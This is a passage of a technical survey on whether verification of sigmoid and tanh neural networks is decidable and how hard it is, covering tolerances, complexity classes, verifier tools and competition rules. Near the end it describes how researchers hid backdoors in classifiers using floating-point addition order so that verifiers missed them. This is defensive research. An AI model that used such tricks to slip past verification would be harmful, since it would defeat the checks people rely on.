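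For equations, the two approaches can give different results. The sentence "there exists x between −1 and 1 with sin(x) = 0" is robust, because sine changes sign and must still cross zero after a small shift. "There exists x between 1 and 2 with sin(x) = 1" is not robust, because sine only touches 1 there. Franek and colleagues can prove the robust sentence with a generalisation of the sign change to several variables. A δ-decision shows only that |sin(x)| ≤ δ for some x. Franek and colleagues criticise the approach of Gao and colleagues for being unable to prove that an equation has an exact solution.

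### The promise version

Bournez and colleagues build the tolerance into a *promise problem*, in which an algorithm only has to be right on instances that satisfy a stated condition. An instance consists of a network, an input region, a target region and a number δ. The correct answer is "yes" if some output lies within distance δ of the target, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. The promise is that one of these conditions holds, so when the nearest output is between δ and 2δ away, an algorithm may give either answer or run forever.

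The table compares the three problems when the target consists of all outputs of at least c.

| Largest output M | Exact query | δ-decision | Promise version |
|---|---|---|---|
| M ≥ c | yes | "δ-sat" | yes |
| c − δ ≤ M < c | no | either answer | yes |
| c − 2δ ≤ M < c − δ | no | "unsat" | no requirement |
| M < c − 2δ | no | "unsat" | no |

In the promise version, "yes" is the required answer even for some networks that are safe by a small margin, so a "yes" does not prove a violation.

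An algorithm for δ-decisions also solves the promise problem if it is run with tolerance δ on the question of whether some output lies within δ of the target. "Unsat" rules out the "yes" condition. "δ-sat" means that some output lies within 2δ of the target, which rules out the "no" condition. An algorithm that only solves the promise problem is less useful to an engineer, because it may give an arbitrary answer without warning when a network does not satisfy the promise, and checking whether the network satisfies it is another threshold question.

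The procedure in Bournez and colleagues' proof guarantees more than the definition requires. It computes an output to within δ/4 and accepts if the computed value is within 3δ/2 of the target. The true output is then within 7δ/4 of the target, whether or not the promise holds. They chose the promise version to study running time, and show that tolerant verification is still NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh.

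### Whether a tolerance changes the question

These methods solve an easier problem than exact verification. A proof that sigmoid verification is δ-decidable has no bearing on Tarski's problem, and a network such as f can satisfy its specification exactly and still be reported "δ-sat" at every tolerance. Reducing δ after each "δ-sat" does not help in such a case, because the repeated runs amount to the same bounding search as before, which never stops when c = M.

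Gao and colleagues reply that a system can hardly count as safe in practice if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. Franek and colleagues point out that manufacturing is imprecise and models are approximate, so engineers look for designs that still work after small changes. A chip also rounds the network's calculations, so a computer could print a value slightly above 1 even if f has been proved never to exceed 1 over the real numbers.

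This reply is convincing for a limit on a voltage or a distance if the engineer chooses δ in the units of that limit. But δ applies to the constraint as written, so multiplying both sides of N(x) ≥ c by 1,000 leaves the exact query unchanged and makes the same δ a thousand times stricter. Repeating a constraint can also make a robust query non-robust. Franek and colleagues note that "x − 1 = 0 for some x between 0 and 2" is robust, but the same equation written twice is not, because a perturbation can shift the two copies differently.

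The reply is weaker for equivalence. Eleftheriadis and colleagues observe that approximate equivalence need not be transitive. If each of ten successive rewrites changes the output by less than ε, the last network can differ from the original by almost 10ε. Two classifiers with nearly equal outputs can also assign different labels to an input on which two classes almost tie, so an engineer who cares about labels has to check them directly.

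In pure mathematics, a tolerance may have no justification. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that one-sided errors are not directly useful for proving theorems, although a prover can keep reducing δ until it gets "unsat". Franek and colleagues add that mathematical theorems are often not robust, and that the only automated way to handle such statements about functions like sine is to use heuristics systematically.

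## Intractable: what hardness results say and leave open

A verifier for sigmoid networks that is allowed a tolerance can be made to stop on every query, but it may take far too long. Hardness results concern this running time. They are lower bounds on a problem's difficulty and do not show whether any algorithm solves it, so an NP-hard problem may be undecidable. An upper bound, such as a proof that the problem belongs to NP, does imply decidability, which is why every NP-complete problem is decidable.

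### NP, ∃ℝ and PSPACE

Results about exact verification mostly refer to three classes:

NP ⊆ ∃ℝ ⊆ PSPACE

A problem belongs to ∃ℝ if a program can translate it in polynomial time into the question of whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys what is known about the class. NP lies inside ∃ℝ because replacing each true-or-false variable with a real number that must be 0 or 1 turns a logical formula into conditions on real numbers. John Canny proved in 1988 that ∃ℝ lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so every problem in these classes is decidable.

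The obvious certificate for a problem in ∃ℝ is the solution itself, but it may be too long to write down. The equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on up to x₃₁ fit on a page, yet x₃₁ has more than a billion binary digits. Irrational solutions can also be hard to certify. For example, nobody has shown that deciding whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ ≥ k for given positive integers is in NP.

According to Schaefer and colleagues, NP might still equal ∃ℝ, although specialists usually consider this unlikely. Nobody has proved that ∃ℝ differs from PSPACE either. A proof that ∃ℝ differs from either class would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, which is still an open problem. The claim that ∃ℝ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones therefore rests on a conjecture.

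### Wurm's classification by activation function

In *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2023) studies verification queries with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. The networks may also contain neurons that pass their input on unchanged. The complexity depends on the activation function:

- If every neuron passes its input on unchanged, the query is a linear program, so the problem is in P.
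- For piecewise-linear functions with rational coefficients that are not linear, such as ReLU, the problem is NP-complete.
- For every nonlinear polynomial, it is ∃ℝ-complete.
- For every nonlinear function that is continuous on some interval, it is at least NP-hard.
- It is ∃ℝ-hard for the exponential function, ELU (which is linear for positive inputs and exponential for negative ones), exp(−|x|), the Gaussian exp(−x²), arctan, and the Gallant–White cosine squasher, which joins two constant pieces with part of a cosine curve.

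The hardness rises from NP to ∃ℝ because queries can multiply unknowns. With neurons that compute x², a query can express any product, because x·y = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. With exponential neurons, the conditions a = exp(A), b = exp(B) and c = exp(A + B) force c = a·b for positive numbers. Wurm remarks that verifying networks with exponential activations amounts to Tarski's exponential function problem. For these networks, ∃ℝ-hardness is proved but decidability is open.

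Unknowns can also multiply each other when the weights are uncertain. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) considers faults in the memory that stores a network's weights, and asks whether any weights and inputs within given ranges produce an unsafe output. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete even if every neuron passes its input on unchanged, and even if the weight ranges are narrow. Unknowns also multiply each other in training, and *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* cites earlier proofs that training is ∃ℝ-complete for linear and ReLU activations, although verification with fixed weights is only in P or NP.

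Simplifying a ReLU network rarely makes verification easier. The problem stays NP-complete with four neurons per hidden layer, and Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. Related questions are about equally hard. For example, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is injective is coNP-complete.

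### What is proved for sigmoid and tanh

In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Wurm describes the ∃ℝ-hardness result as covering "various sigmoidal functions". The functions in the theorem include arctan, which has a similar S shape, but not the logistic sigmoid σ or tanh. Wurm proves only NP-hardness for those two, and lists as an open question whether the sigmoid can be classified more precisely and related to ∃ℝ.

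Applied to the sigmoid, the NP-hardness proof uses the condition

σ(x) + σ(1 − x) = σ(0) + σ(1), with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The sigmoid curve bends downwards for positive inputs, so the left side is larger than the right unless x is 0 or 1. At x = 0.5, for example, the sides are about 1.245 and 1.231. A query can therefore force its inputs to be 0 or 1, like true-or-false variables. The clause "p or not q or r" becomes the linear condition p + (1 − q) + r ≥ 1, so a verifier for sigmoid networks could decide whether any logical formula made of such clauses is satisfiable.

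One can strengthen this to ∃ℝ-hardness by representing positive numbers by their logarithms, as in the earlier argument that NLReLU seems unnecessary. The reduction starts from ETR-INV, which Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow proved ∃ℝ-complete and which Wurm also uses. Its variables lie between 1/2 and 2, and its constraints have only two forms, a + b = c and a·b = 1. If A = ln a and B = ln b, then a·b = 1 becomes A + B = 0, and the logarithms lie between −ln 2 and ln 2. Sigmoid neurons can express a + b = c as in the earlier argument.

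Each constraint becomes a fixed number of sigmoid neurons and linear conditions, and all inputs lie between −1 and 1. Exact verification is therefore ∃ℝ-hard for sigmoid networks and, by rescaling, for tanh networks. This argument is not in Wurm's papers, so citing Wurm's 2023 theorem for the ∃ℝ-hardness of sigmoid or tanh is a mistake, even though the conclusion is right. The argument gives no upper bound, so it leaves open whether these networks have a sound and complete verifier.

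### Hardness up to a tolerance

Sigmoid verification is NP-hard even without exact equalities. Suppose a verifier may relax every condition in the satisfiability query above by δ = 0.01. At x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, the left side of the sigmoid condition exceeds the right side by 0.0103, which is more than δ, so each input must be below 0.25 or above 0.75. Rounding the inputs to 0 and 1 then satisfies every clause, because three false terms would add up to less than 0.75, and the relaxed clause requires at least 0.99. A δ-decision for this query therefore still decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

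Theorem 10 of Bournez and colleagues shows that tolerant verification is not only NP-hard but NP-complete for a wide range of activation functions. It concerns the promise version, with its gap between δ and 2δ. The theorem applies to networks with at most six neurons per hidden layer, provided that the activation function

- is continuous and not a polynomial,
- is continuously differentiable at some point, with a nonzero derivative there, and
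- can be computed in polynomial time, along with a bound on its slope over any bounded interval.

Bournez and colleagues list sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish, ELU, softplus, arctan, the Gaussian and ReLU among the functions that meet these conditions.

Tolerant verification is in NP because a rounded input can serve as the certificate. The slope bounds limit how much each layer can amplify a rounding error, so the number of digits needed grows only polynomially with network size. The hardness proof starts from ReLU networks with four neurons per layer and approximates ReLU with the other activation function, which takes two more neurons per layer. By this classification, tolerant verification is equally hard for sigmoid and ReLU networks.

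The definition with a single target region also covers specifications that combine several linear conditions on a network's outputs with "and", "or" and "not". Theorem 3 of Isac and colleagues establishes this by reducing verification to *reachability*, which here means asking whether a network's single output can be at least 0. Given a network N and such a specification, they add neurons to form a network N′ with one output and one additional input ε between 0 and 1, excluding 0. Some input to N meets the specification exactly when some input to N′ gives an output of at least 0. The size of N′ is proportional to the combined size of N and the specification.

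For the specification "y₁ > 0 and y₁ ≥ y₂", the output of N′ is

−ReLU(ε − y₁) − ReLU(y₂ − y₁).

Neither term can be positive, so the output reaches 0 only if both terms are 0, which means y₁ ≥ ε and y₁ ≥ y₂. Since ε can be any small positive number, some ε satisfies y₁ ≥ ε exactly when y₁ > 0.

Isac and colleagues credit Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska with showing that reachability up to a tolerance is NP-complete for activation functions with bounded slope. Their own contribution is the reduction, after which the tolerance applies to the final output of N′. If the output in the example may be as low as −0.01, y₁ can fall short of ε and of y₂ by at most 0.01 in total. Isac and colleagues note that a tolerance on every neuron would be a more intuitive definition, and leave open how the two definitions compare.

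### The results by activation function

In the table, "if Schanuel" means that exact verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. For arctan and the cosine squasher, this follows from the result that covers both the exponential function and sine restricted to a bounded interval.

| Activation | Exact verification decidable? | Exact hardness | Hardness up to a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
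| Identity only | yes | in P | in P |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | yes | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nonlinear polynomials | yes | ∃ℝ-complete | outside Theorem 10 |
| Exponential, exp(−\|x\|), ELU, Gaussian | if Schanuel | ∃ℝ-hard | NP-complete for ELU and Gaussian |
| Arctan, cosine squasher | if Schanuel | ∃ℝ-hard | NP-complete for arctan |
| Sigmoid, tanh | if Schanuel | NP-hard by Wurm's theorem, ∃ℝ-hard by the argument above | NP-complete |
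| GELU | no conditional result from T_exp | NP-hard | NP-complete |

### Decidable problems with a high cost

Quantized networks store numbers in a few bits, often eight, to save memory and energy. Verifying one is decidable because there are only finitely many inputs and a program can try them all. But trying them all is impractical, since an image with 784 pixels of eight bits each has 2⁶²⁷² possible values, a number with 1,889 digits. A sigmoid network as a chip computes it, with rounding, also has finitely many inputs, so its exact verification is decidable without Schanuel's conjecture.

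Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a *bit-vector* formula, which can refer to individual bits of the output. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with alternating quantifiers is true. If the formula has k "for all" variables, they have 2ᵏ combinations of values, and a single 2ᵏ-bit number can store a truth table for all of them. The instance stays short because the number of bits, written in binary, takes only k + 1 digits.

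They conclude that quantized networks are harder to verify than idealized ones with real numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that this depends on how the instance describes the network:

- If the weights are already in the quantized format, verification is NP-complete, for linear and for bit-vector specifications. An unsafe input is then a short certificate, since each of its entries is about as long as a weight.
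- If the instance contains a network with ordinary rational weights and gives the bit width separately in binary, verification is still NP-complete for linear specifications. For bit-vector specifications it is PSPACE-complete with fixed-point numbers. With general floating-point numbers it is PSPACE-hard, and the best upper bound is nondeterministic exponential time.

In the PSPACE-hard case, 20 binary digits are enough to specify a width of a million bits, so even writing down one input takes exponentially long relative to the size of the instance. An eight-bit network on an ordinary chip has a small, fixed width, and verifying it belongs to the same complexity class as verifying a ReLU network with real numbers. The PSPACE-hardness result is correct, but it is weak evidence that quantization itself makes verification harder in practice.

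### Open problems with easy instances

Nobody knows whether exact sigmoid verification is decidable, but many instances are easy. Sampling and bounding settle every threshold query on a closed box except when the threshold equals the largest output. If the threshold is far above the largest output, a single pass of interval arithmetic may be enough to prove safety. The open question is whether one algorithm can handle every instance, and the instances that make this difficult may rarely or never arise in practice.

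Conversely, the hard instances of a decidable problem need not be isolated. Wurm reports a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian, who adds small random noise to every weight and bias of a ReLU network before verifying it. If a sound and complete verifier ran in expected polynomial time on all such perturbed networks, randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most researchers think impossible. The result does not show that most networks are hard to verify, since a few very slow cases can dominate an average.

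NP-hardness means that if P ≠ NP, every sound and complete verifier exceeds any fixed polynomial time limit on infinitely many queries. Some users will therefore see timeouts, but the theorem does not identify which queries cause them or rule out large speedups on the others. Henzinger and colleagues followed their hardness proof with three techniques that made verification up to a thousand times faster than existing methods on robustness benchmarks. NP-hardness also does not force a tool to approximate, because a ReLU verifier can use exact arithmetic throughout, and every answer it gives before the time limit is then exact.

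## What a verification tool can promise for a smooth network

Since nobody knows whether exact verification of sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable, the developers of a tool for these networks have to choose a guarantee that they can keep. There are four main options:

1. The tool answers every query correctly in finite time.
2. All the tool's answers are correct, and it stops on every query that is not a boundary case.
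3. The tool always stops, and its answers are correct up to a tolerance δ that the user chooses.
4. All the tool's answers are correct, but it may report "unknown" or run out of time on any query.

Nobody can yet promise a correct answer to every query without assuming Schanuel's conjecture. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer on smooth networks. The closest candidate is Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure, which is sound but might run forever on some queries if the conjecture is false. None of the tools discussed below uses this approach.

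A tool can promise, without relying on any conjecture, to stop on every threshold query over a closed box except boundary cases, because sampling and bounding settle the rest. However, the tool must be able to increase its numerical precision. If it uses 64-bit arithmetic throughout, its rounding errors will exceed a small enough margin, and cutting the box into smaller pieces will no longer help.

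A tool can also guarantee correctness up to a tolerance δ without relying on a conjecture, because sampling and bounding yield δ-decisions. Conversely, a tool that makes δ-decisions can settle every query except boundary cases if it is run on the thresholds c and c + δ with smaller and smaller values of δ.

A verification tool can guarantee soundness for any activation function that a program can bound, including GELU. Soundness alone is a weak guarantee, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. The value of a tool that guarantees only soundness depends on how many queries it answers in practice, which can only be measured by experiment.

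### What developers mean by "complete"

Isac and colleagues call a verifier complete if it terminates on every query. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls it complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. The paper points out that, by this definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete, although it is not sound. The definition also allows a complete verifier to answer "unknown" for every unsafe network.

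dReal is a general solver for formulas with nonlinear functions, built on the theory of Gao and colleagues. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) calls an algorithm "delta-complete" if it always terminates with correct δ-decisions, and presents dReal as a solver of this kind for existential formulas. It can also produce a logical proof of its answer for another program to check. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, extended the method to formulas of the form "there exists, for all", which arise in the search for an invariant. The prefix "delta" is essential, because dReal does not promise to settle boundary cases exactly.

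Marabou is a verifier designed for neural networks. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe its core solver as sound and complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints, which covers ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh. For those two functions Marabou has a separate module, and the developers claim only that it makes the reasoning more precise. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, explain the method behind it:

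1. Replace each sigmoid by a region between straight lines that contains the curve over the neuron's input range.
2. Try to prove the property for all values in these regions. If this works, the property also holds for the real network.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample that caused the failure and check it against the true sigmoids. If it satisfies them, the network violates the property.
4. If it does not, tighten the regions to exclude this false counterexample and return to step 2.

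Each round makes progress, but new false counterexamples may keep appearing forever. This happens with the network σ(x) + σ(−x), whose output is always 1. An upper bound made of finitely many straight pieces touches a sigmoid at only finitely many points. Everywhere else, the upper bounds for the two neurons add up to more than 1, so the method can never prove that the output is at most 1.

The verifier α,β-CROWN also encloses each activation function between straight lines. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added a search called GenBaB for sigmoid, tanh, sine, GELU and other nonlinear functions. The search repeatedly picks a neuron, splits its input range in two and computes new bounds for each half, where straight lines fit the curve more closely. It succeeds when the bounds prove the property on every piece, and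 fails when time runs out. Shi and colleagues do not call this method complete.

They tested it on small image classifiers, after removing images that were easy to verify or for which an attack found a counterexample. For a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, the search raised the number of images proved robust from 28 to 58 out of 100, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The other 42 had neither a proof nor a known counterexample. For a tanh network with six layers of the same size, the number rose only from 6 to 10.

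Shi and colleagues also found a problem with an earlier result for Marabou's sigmoid method. Its developers had reported verifying 96 of 100 images for one network, but counterexamples from an attack left at most 92 verifiable. If both counts refer to the same images, at least four of the reported verifications were wrong. Even when a method is mathematically proven sound, the program that implements it can contain errors.

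Developers also use "complete" for a search that would settle every query if it had unlimited time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) on the latest annual contest for these tools, uses the word this way. For one benchmark, a contributor ran "complete verification" with α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. This use of the word is defensible for ReLU networks because the search has finitely many cases, but for sigmoid networks further cuts never stop being useful.

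Vibecheck came second in the contest, and its developers call it a "decision procedure for neural networks". In logic, a decision procedure always stops with the right answer. They entered Vibecheck in all 30 benchmarks. At least four of these contain sigmoids, and nobody has proved that a decision procedure exists for networks with sigmoids.

| Tool or source | Use of "complete" | What it covers for sigmoid and tanh |
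|---|---|---|
| Isac and colleagues | terminates on every query | no known verifier that is also sound |
| Szász and colleagues | returns "true" for every true property | even an unsound search can qualify |
| dReal | "delta-complete": always stops, correct up to δ | existential queries with bounded variables |
| Marabou 2.0 | sound and complete for piecewise-linear constraints | nothing |
| α,β-CROWN with GenBaB | not claimed for this method | nothing |
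| VNN-COMP 2026 | often a search that may still time out | no guarantee of termination |

### Verifying a sigmoid controller with soundness alone

Ivanov and colleagues verified a neural-network controller for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill to its goal, so it must first back up the opposite hill to gain momentum. At each step k, the controller reads the position p and velocity v and chooses an acceleration command u between −1 and 1. The car then moves according to

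p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k),
v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.0015·u(k) − 0.0025·cos(3p(k)).

Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 0.1·u². The task usually counts as solved if the car averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove the stronger claim that the car earns at least 90 points from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. Their tool, Verisig, avoids computing exponentials by using the fact that the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. For a neuron with input x, let g(t) = σ(t·x). Then g(0) = 1/2, g(1) = σ(x), and

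g′(t) = x·g(t)·(1 − g(t)).

Solving this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore gives the neuron's output. Verisig turns each layer of the network into a set of such equations and combines them with the equations for the car to form a *hybrid system*, which switches between several sets of differential equations. An existing tool for hybrid systems, Flow*, then computes a region that contains every path the system can take from a given set of starting points.

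Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and verified 12 of them, taking 465 to 1,424 seconds for each and about three hours in total. They proved that the car needs at most 100 steps for ten of these intervals, and at most 109 and 112 for the other two. Verification failed on the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, where they then found a real counterexample, a car that starts at −0.6 and earns only 88 points.

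The open question of decidability did not prevent an answer here. The counterexample misses the target by two points, and on the other intervals the margins were large enough to allow for Flow*'s overestimate of the regions. The claim also covers a limited number of steps, so the undecidability of controllers that run forever does not apply. In a second case study, Ivanov and colleagues proved that a quadrotor with a neural-network controller stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path. They divided its starting positions into 16 parts, each of which took between 11 minutes and an hour to verify.

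They chose Flow* over dReach, a tool for hybrid systems that guarantees δ-decisions, because Flow* scaled better and could handle networks with a few hundred neurons per layer. Flow* comes with no decidability claim, and when it fails to prove a property, the user cannot tell whether the controller is unsafe or the computed region is too large. A "δ-sat" answer from dReach would leave a similar doubt.

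### Scoring and counterexamples in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. In most cases the organisers do not know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. A mistaken claim of safety earns full points if nobody finds a counterexample.

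SobolBox's developer describes the entrant's safety verdicts as unsound because they rest on the most extreme outputs the tool has found rather than on guaranteed bounds. SobolBox still scored 450.8 out of a possible 2,400 points in the main track, with only two answers counted as wrong or missing a counterexample. Two benchmarks make such errors easier to catch. One encodes logical formulas whose answers the organisers know in advance, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

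The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier contests allowed a counterexample to miss the constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, since one tool might prove the original property while another found a point that violated only the relaxed version. Under the new rules, the input must lie exactly in the specified region, and a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime computes the output:

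- If the output meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is valid, and tools that reported "safe" lose points.
- If it misses them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it gets full points, but tools that reported "safe" keep theirs.

Contradictory answers can still both earn full points within this narrow band, as in a δ-decision with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds its calculations. A counterexample very close to the threshold might therefore pass on one computer and fail on another.

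### The real-valued function and the program that runs

The theorems about sigmoid networks concern functions of real numbers, whereas a deployed network is a program that rounds after almost every operation. Like a quantized network, it has finitely many possible inputs, so its verification is decidable, but checking every input usually takes too long. Even the Mountain Car controller, with two 32-bit inputs, has up to 2⁶⁴ input pairs, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 585 years.

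With a single 32-bit input, however, exhaustive checking is practical. There are about 2.1 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, so a computer can evaluate σ(x) + σ(−x) at each one and report whether the program ever returns a value above 1. The result would hold only for that program, not for the real-valued function.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. The order in which a computer adds up a neuron's inputs can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once.

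Szász and colleagues used this effect to hide backdoors from verifiers. They added a neuron that computes such a sum to a classifier of handwritten digits, and used the result to switch the network between right and wrong labels. One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when the same processor handled one at a time.

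Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four backdoored networks. Every configuration missed the backdoor triggered by a change of numerical precision. Of the backdoors triggered by the order of the additions, all ten configurations detected the easiest, four detected a harder one and none detected the hardest. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so it shows a possible failure rather than an observed one.

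Nine of the ten configurations used 64-bit arithmetic. The backdoors these nine missed are inactive in exact arithmetic, so it was correct to prove the real-valued network robust, but that proof does not carry over to the program. Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the real-valued function and *practically sound* if they hold for the deployed program. They know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of operations can vary. Their test networks used ReLU. Sigmoid networks have an additional source of error because software libraries approximate the exponential function, and not all in the same way.

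Some developers mention rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, claim that it has "floating-point soundness" when run on an ordinary processor. The phrase may mean only that the tool's own rounding errors never invalidate its bounds on the real-valued function. That guarantee would not cover every result the deployed program might produce.

If the program always adds in the same known order, interval arithmetic can give practically sound bounds. Szász and colleagues prove this for sums, provided that the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the largest and smallest results, which they suspect is NP-hard.

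A cruder solution is to prove the property with a margin that covers all possible rounding errors. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error of adding n numbers, in any order, to about (n − 1)·u·S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding (2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic). A developer can add up such errors through all the layers, along with the errors in the exponential, to find a number r that bounds the difference between the program's output and the real-valued output N(x). A proof that N(x) stays below c − r then shows that the program's output stays below c, whatever the order of the additions.

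This method would not miss a backdoor of the kind described above. For the 32-bit sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the exact result is 1 but the error limit is about 4, so the verifier would have to treat the neuron's value as uncertain. The drawback is that r may be too large for a deep network to pass. However, the proof about N itself needs only bounding and doesn't rely on a conjecture.

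## How papers describe the status of smooth-network verification

Most engineers learn whether sigmoid networks can be verified exactly from a sentence in a paper's introduction or related-work section. This section compares fifteen statements from eight works dated between 2018 and 2026. Most of these works prove or cite the relevant theorems, and the others came from one search of a preprint server. The sample is not representative, and ten of the statements come from three papers, so the share of errors among them can't be used to estimate the share in the wider literature.

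### Statements about practical difficulty

Developers of verifiers mostly describe sigmoid networks as hard in practice and do not discuss decidability. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) calls activation functions other than ReLU a key obstacle to scaling verification to large language models. This is an empirical observation about current tools. It does not mean that sigmoid networks are harder in the worst case, since verification up to a tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks.

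*PRIMA* (2021) presents a method that encloses the activation functions of several neurons in one joint convex region. Computing the smallest such region exactly is "merely slow" for ReLU but "becomes infeasible" for tanh and sigmoid. The exact computation can take minutes for a group of three neurons, while the paper's approximate method takes 10 milliseconds. "Exact" refers only to this geometric step, which would still only approximate tanh and sigmoid because it starts from inexact bounds on their curves.

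*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) replaces the sigmoid curve with a row of rectangles. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the output may be anything between 0.5 and 0.73. The text correctly describes this method as sound but not complete, where completeness means being able to find counterexamples. Readers could mistake this for a claim about the verification problem itself, but nobody has proved that a complete verifier for sigmoid networks is impossible.

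### Statements about decidability

Several statements match the theorems behind them. Ivanov and colleagues write that verification of general sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and their translation into T_exp supports this. Bollig names all four activation functions in the equivalence with T_exp and calls the decidability of T_exp "unknown". Isac and colleagues describe the undecidable theory they mention as real arithmetic with the exponential function, sine and the constants log 2 and π, which is consistent with Richardson's theorem.

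Isac and colleagues are right in substance but imprecise when they report that verification with Gaussian or arctan activations is at least as hard as deciding formulas of real arithmetic. Wurm's theorem, which they cite, shows this only for existential formulas. The best general algorithms for formulas with alternating quantifiers take far longer than those for existential formulas.

Ivanov and colleagues correctly say that sigmoid verification is δ-decidable, but they attribute this to relaxing all constraints by δ. Relaxing N(x) ≥ c to N(x) ≥ c − δ only produces another exact query, which has its own boundary case when the largest output equals c − δ. The problem becomes decidable because the algorithm may give either answer when the original query is false and the relaxed one is true.

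Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) also mention undecidability when they discuss the sigmoid in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*. The table lists all fifteen statements.

| Source | Statement | Comparison with the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | correct |
| Ivanov and colleagues | δ-decidable | correct, but loosely explained |
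| Ivanov and colleagues | decidable with one hidden layer | their theorem excludes every rational box of positive width |
| Abrahamsen and colleagues | analytic functions "may be undecidable", by Richardson's theorem | the theorem needs sine |
| *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* | enclosing the sigmoid is sound but not complete | correct for the method |
| *PRIMA* | exact convex hull infeasible | correct for one step of a method |
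| Isac and colleagues | undecidable with both exp and sine | correct |
| Isac and colleagues | equivalent to Tarski's problem for a set "including Sigmoid and tanh" | true, but the set must also contain NLReLU |
| Isac and colleagues | the same for "smooth and piecewise-smooth" functions | too broad |
| Isac and colleagues | decidable with one hidden layer | necessary conditions missing |
| Isac and colleagues | Gaussian and arctan at least as hard as real arithmetic | proved for existential formulas |
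| *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* | non-ReLU functions hinder scaling | an observation about tools |
| Bournez and colleagues | decidability for smooth functions "rests on contested hypotheses" | conditional, but on an unproved conjecture that experts expect to be true |
| Bournez and colleagues | outside the polynomial hierarchy | not proved |
| Bollig | equivalent to T_exp with NLReLU included; status "unknown" | correct |

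### Richardson's theorem and the sigmoid

Abrahamsen and colleagues prove that training a network is ∃ℝ-complete, even if every neuron passes its input on unchanged. To show that the problem is in ∃ℝ, they use an idealised computer, the real RAM, which stores real numbers exactly and adds or multiplies them in one step. The machine takes the weights as the certificate and computes the total error.

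Their definition of the training problem allows any activation function, so they add that membership in ∃ℝ is unclear for functions such as the sigmoid, because the real RAM cannot compute exponentials. This caution is justified. They also give an unjustified reason for it, writing that by Richardson's theorem, computations with analytic functions "may be undecidable".

An analytic function equals a power series near every point. Sine and the sigmoid are analytic, but so are polynomials, and training with polynomial activations is decidable because the real RAM can compute them. Richardson's proof uses the zeros of sine to identify the integers, and the sigmoid can't replace sine there. The word "may" keeps the sentence from being false, but its position directly after the formula for the sigmoid suggests that the theorem applies to that function.

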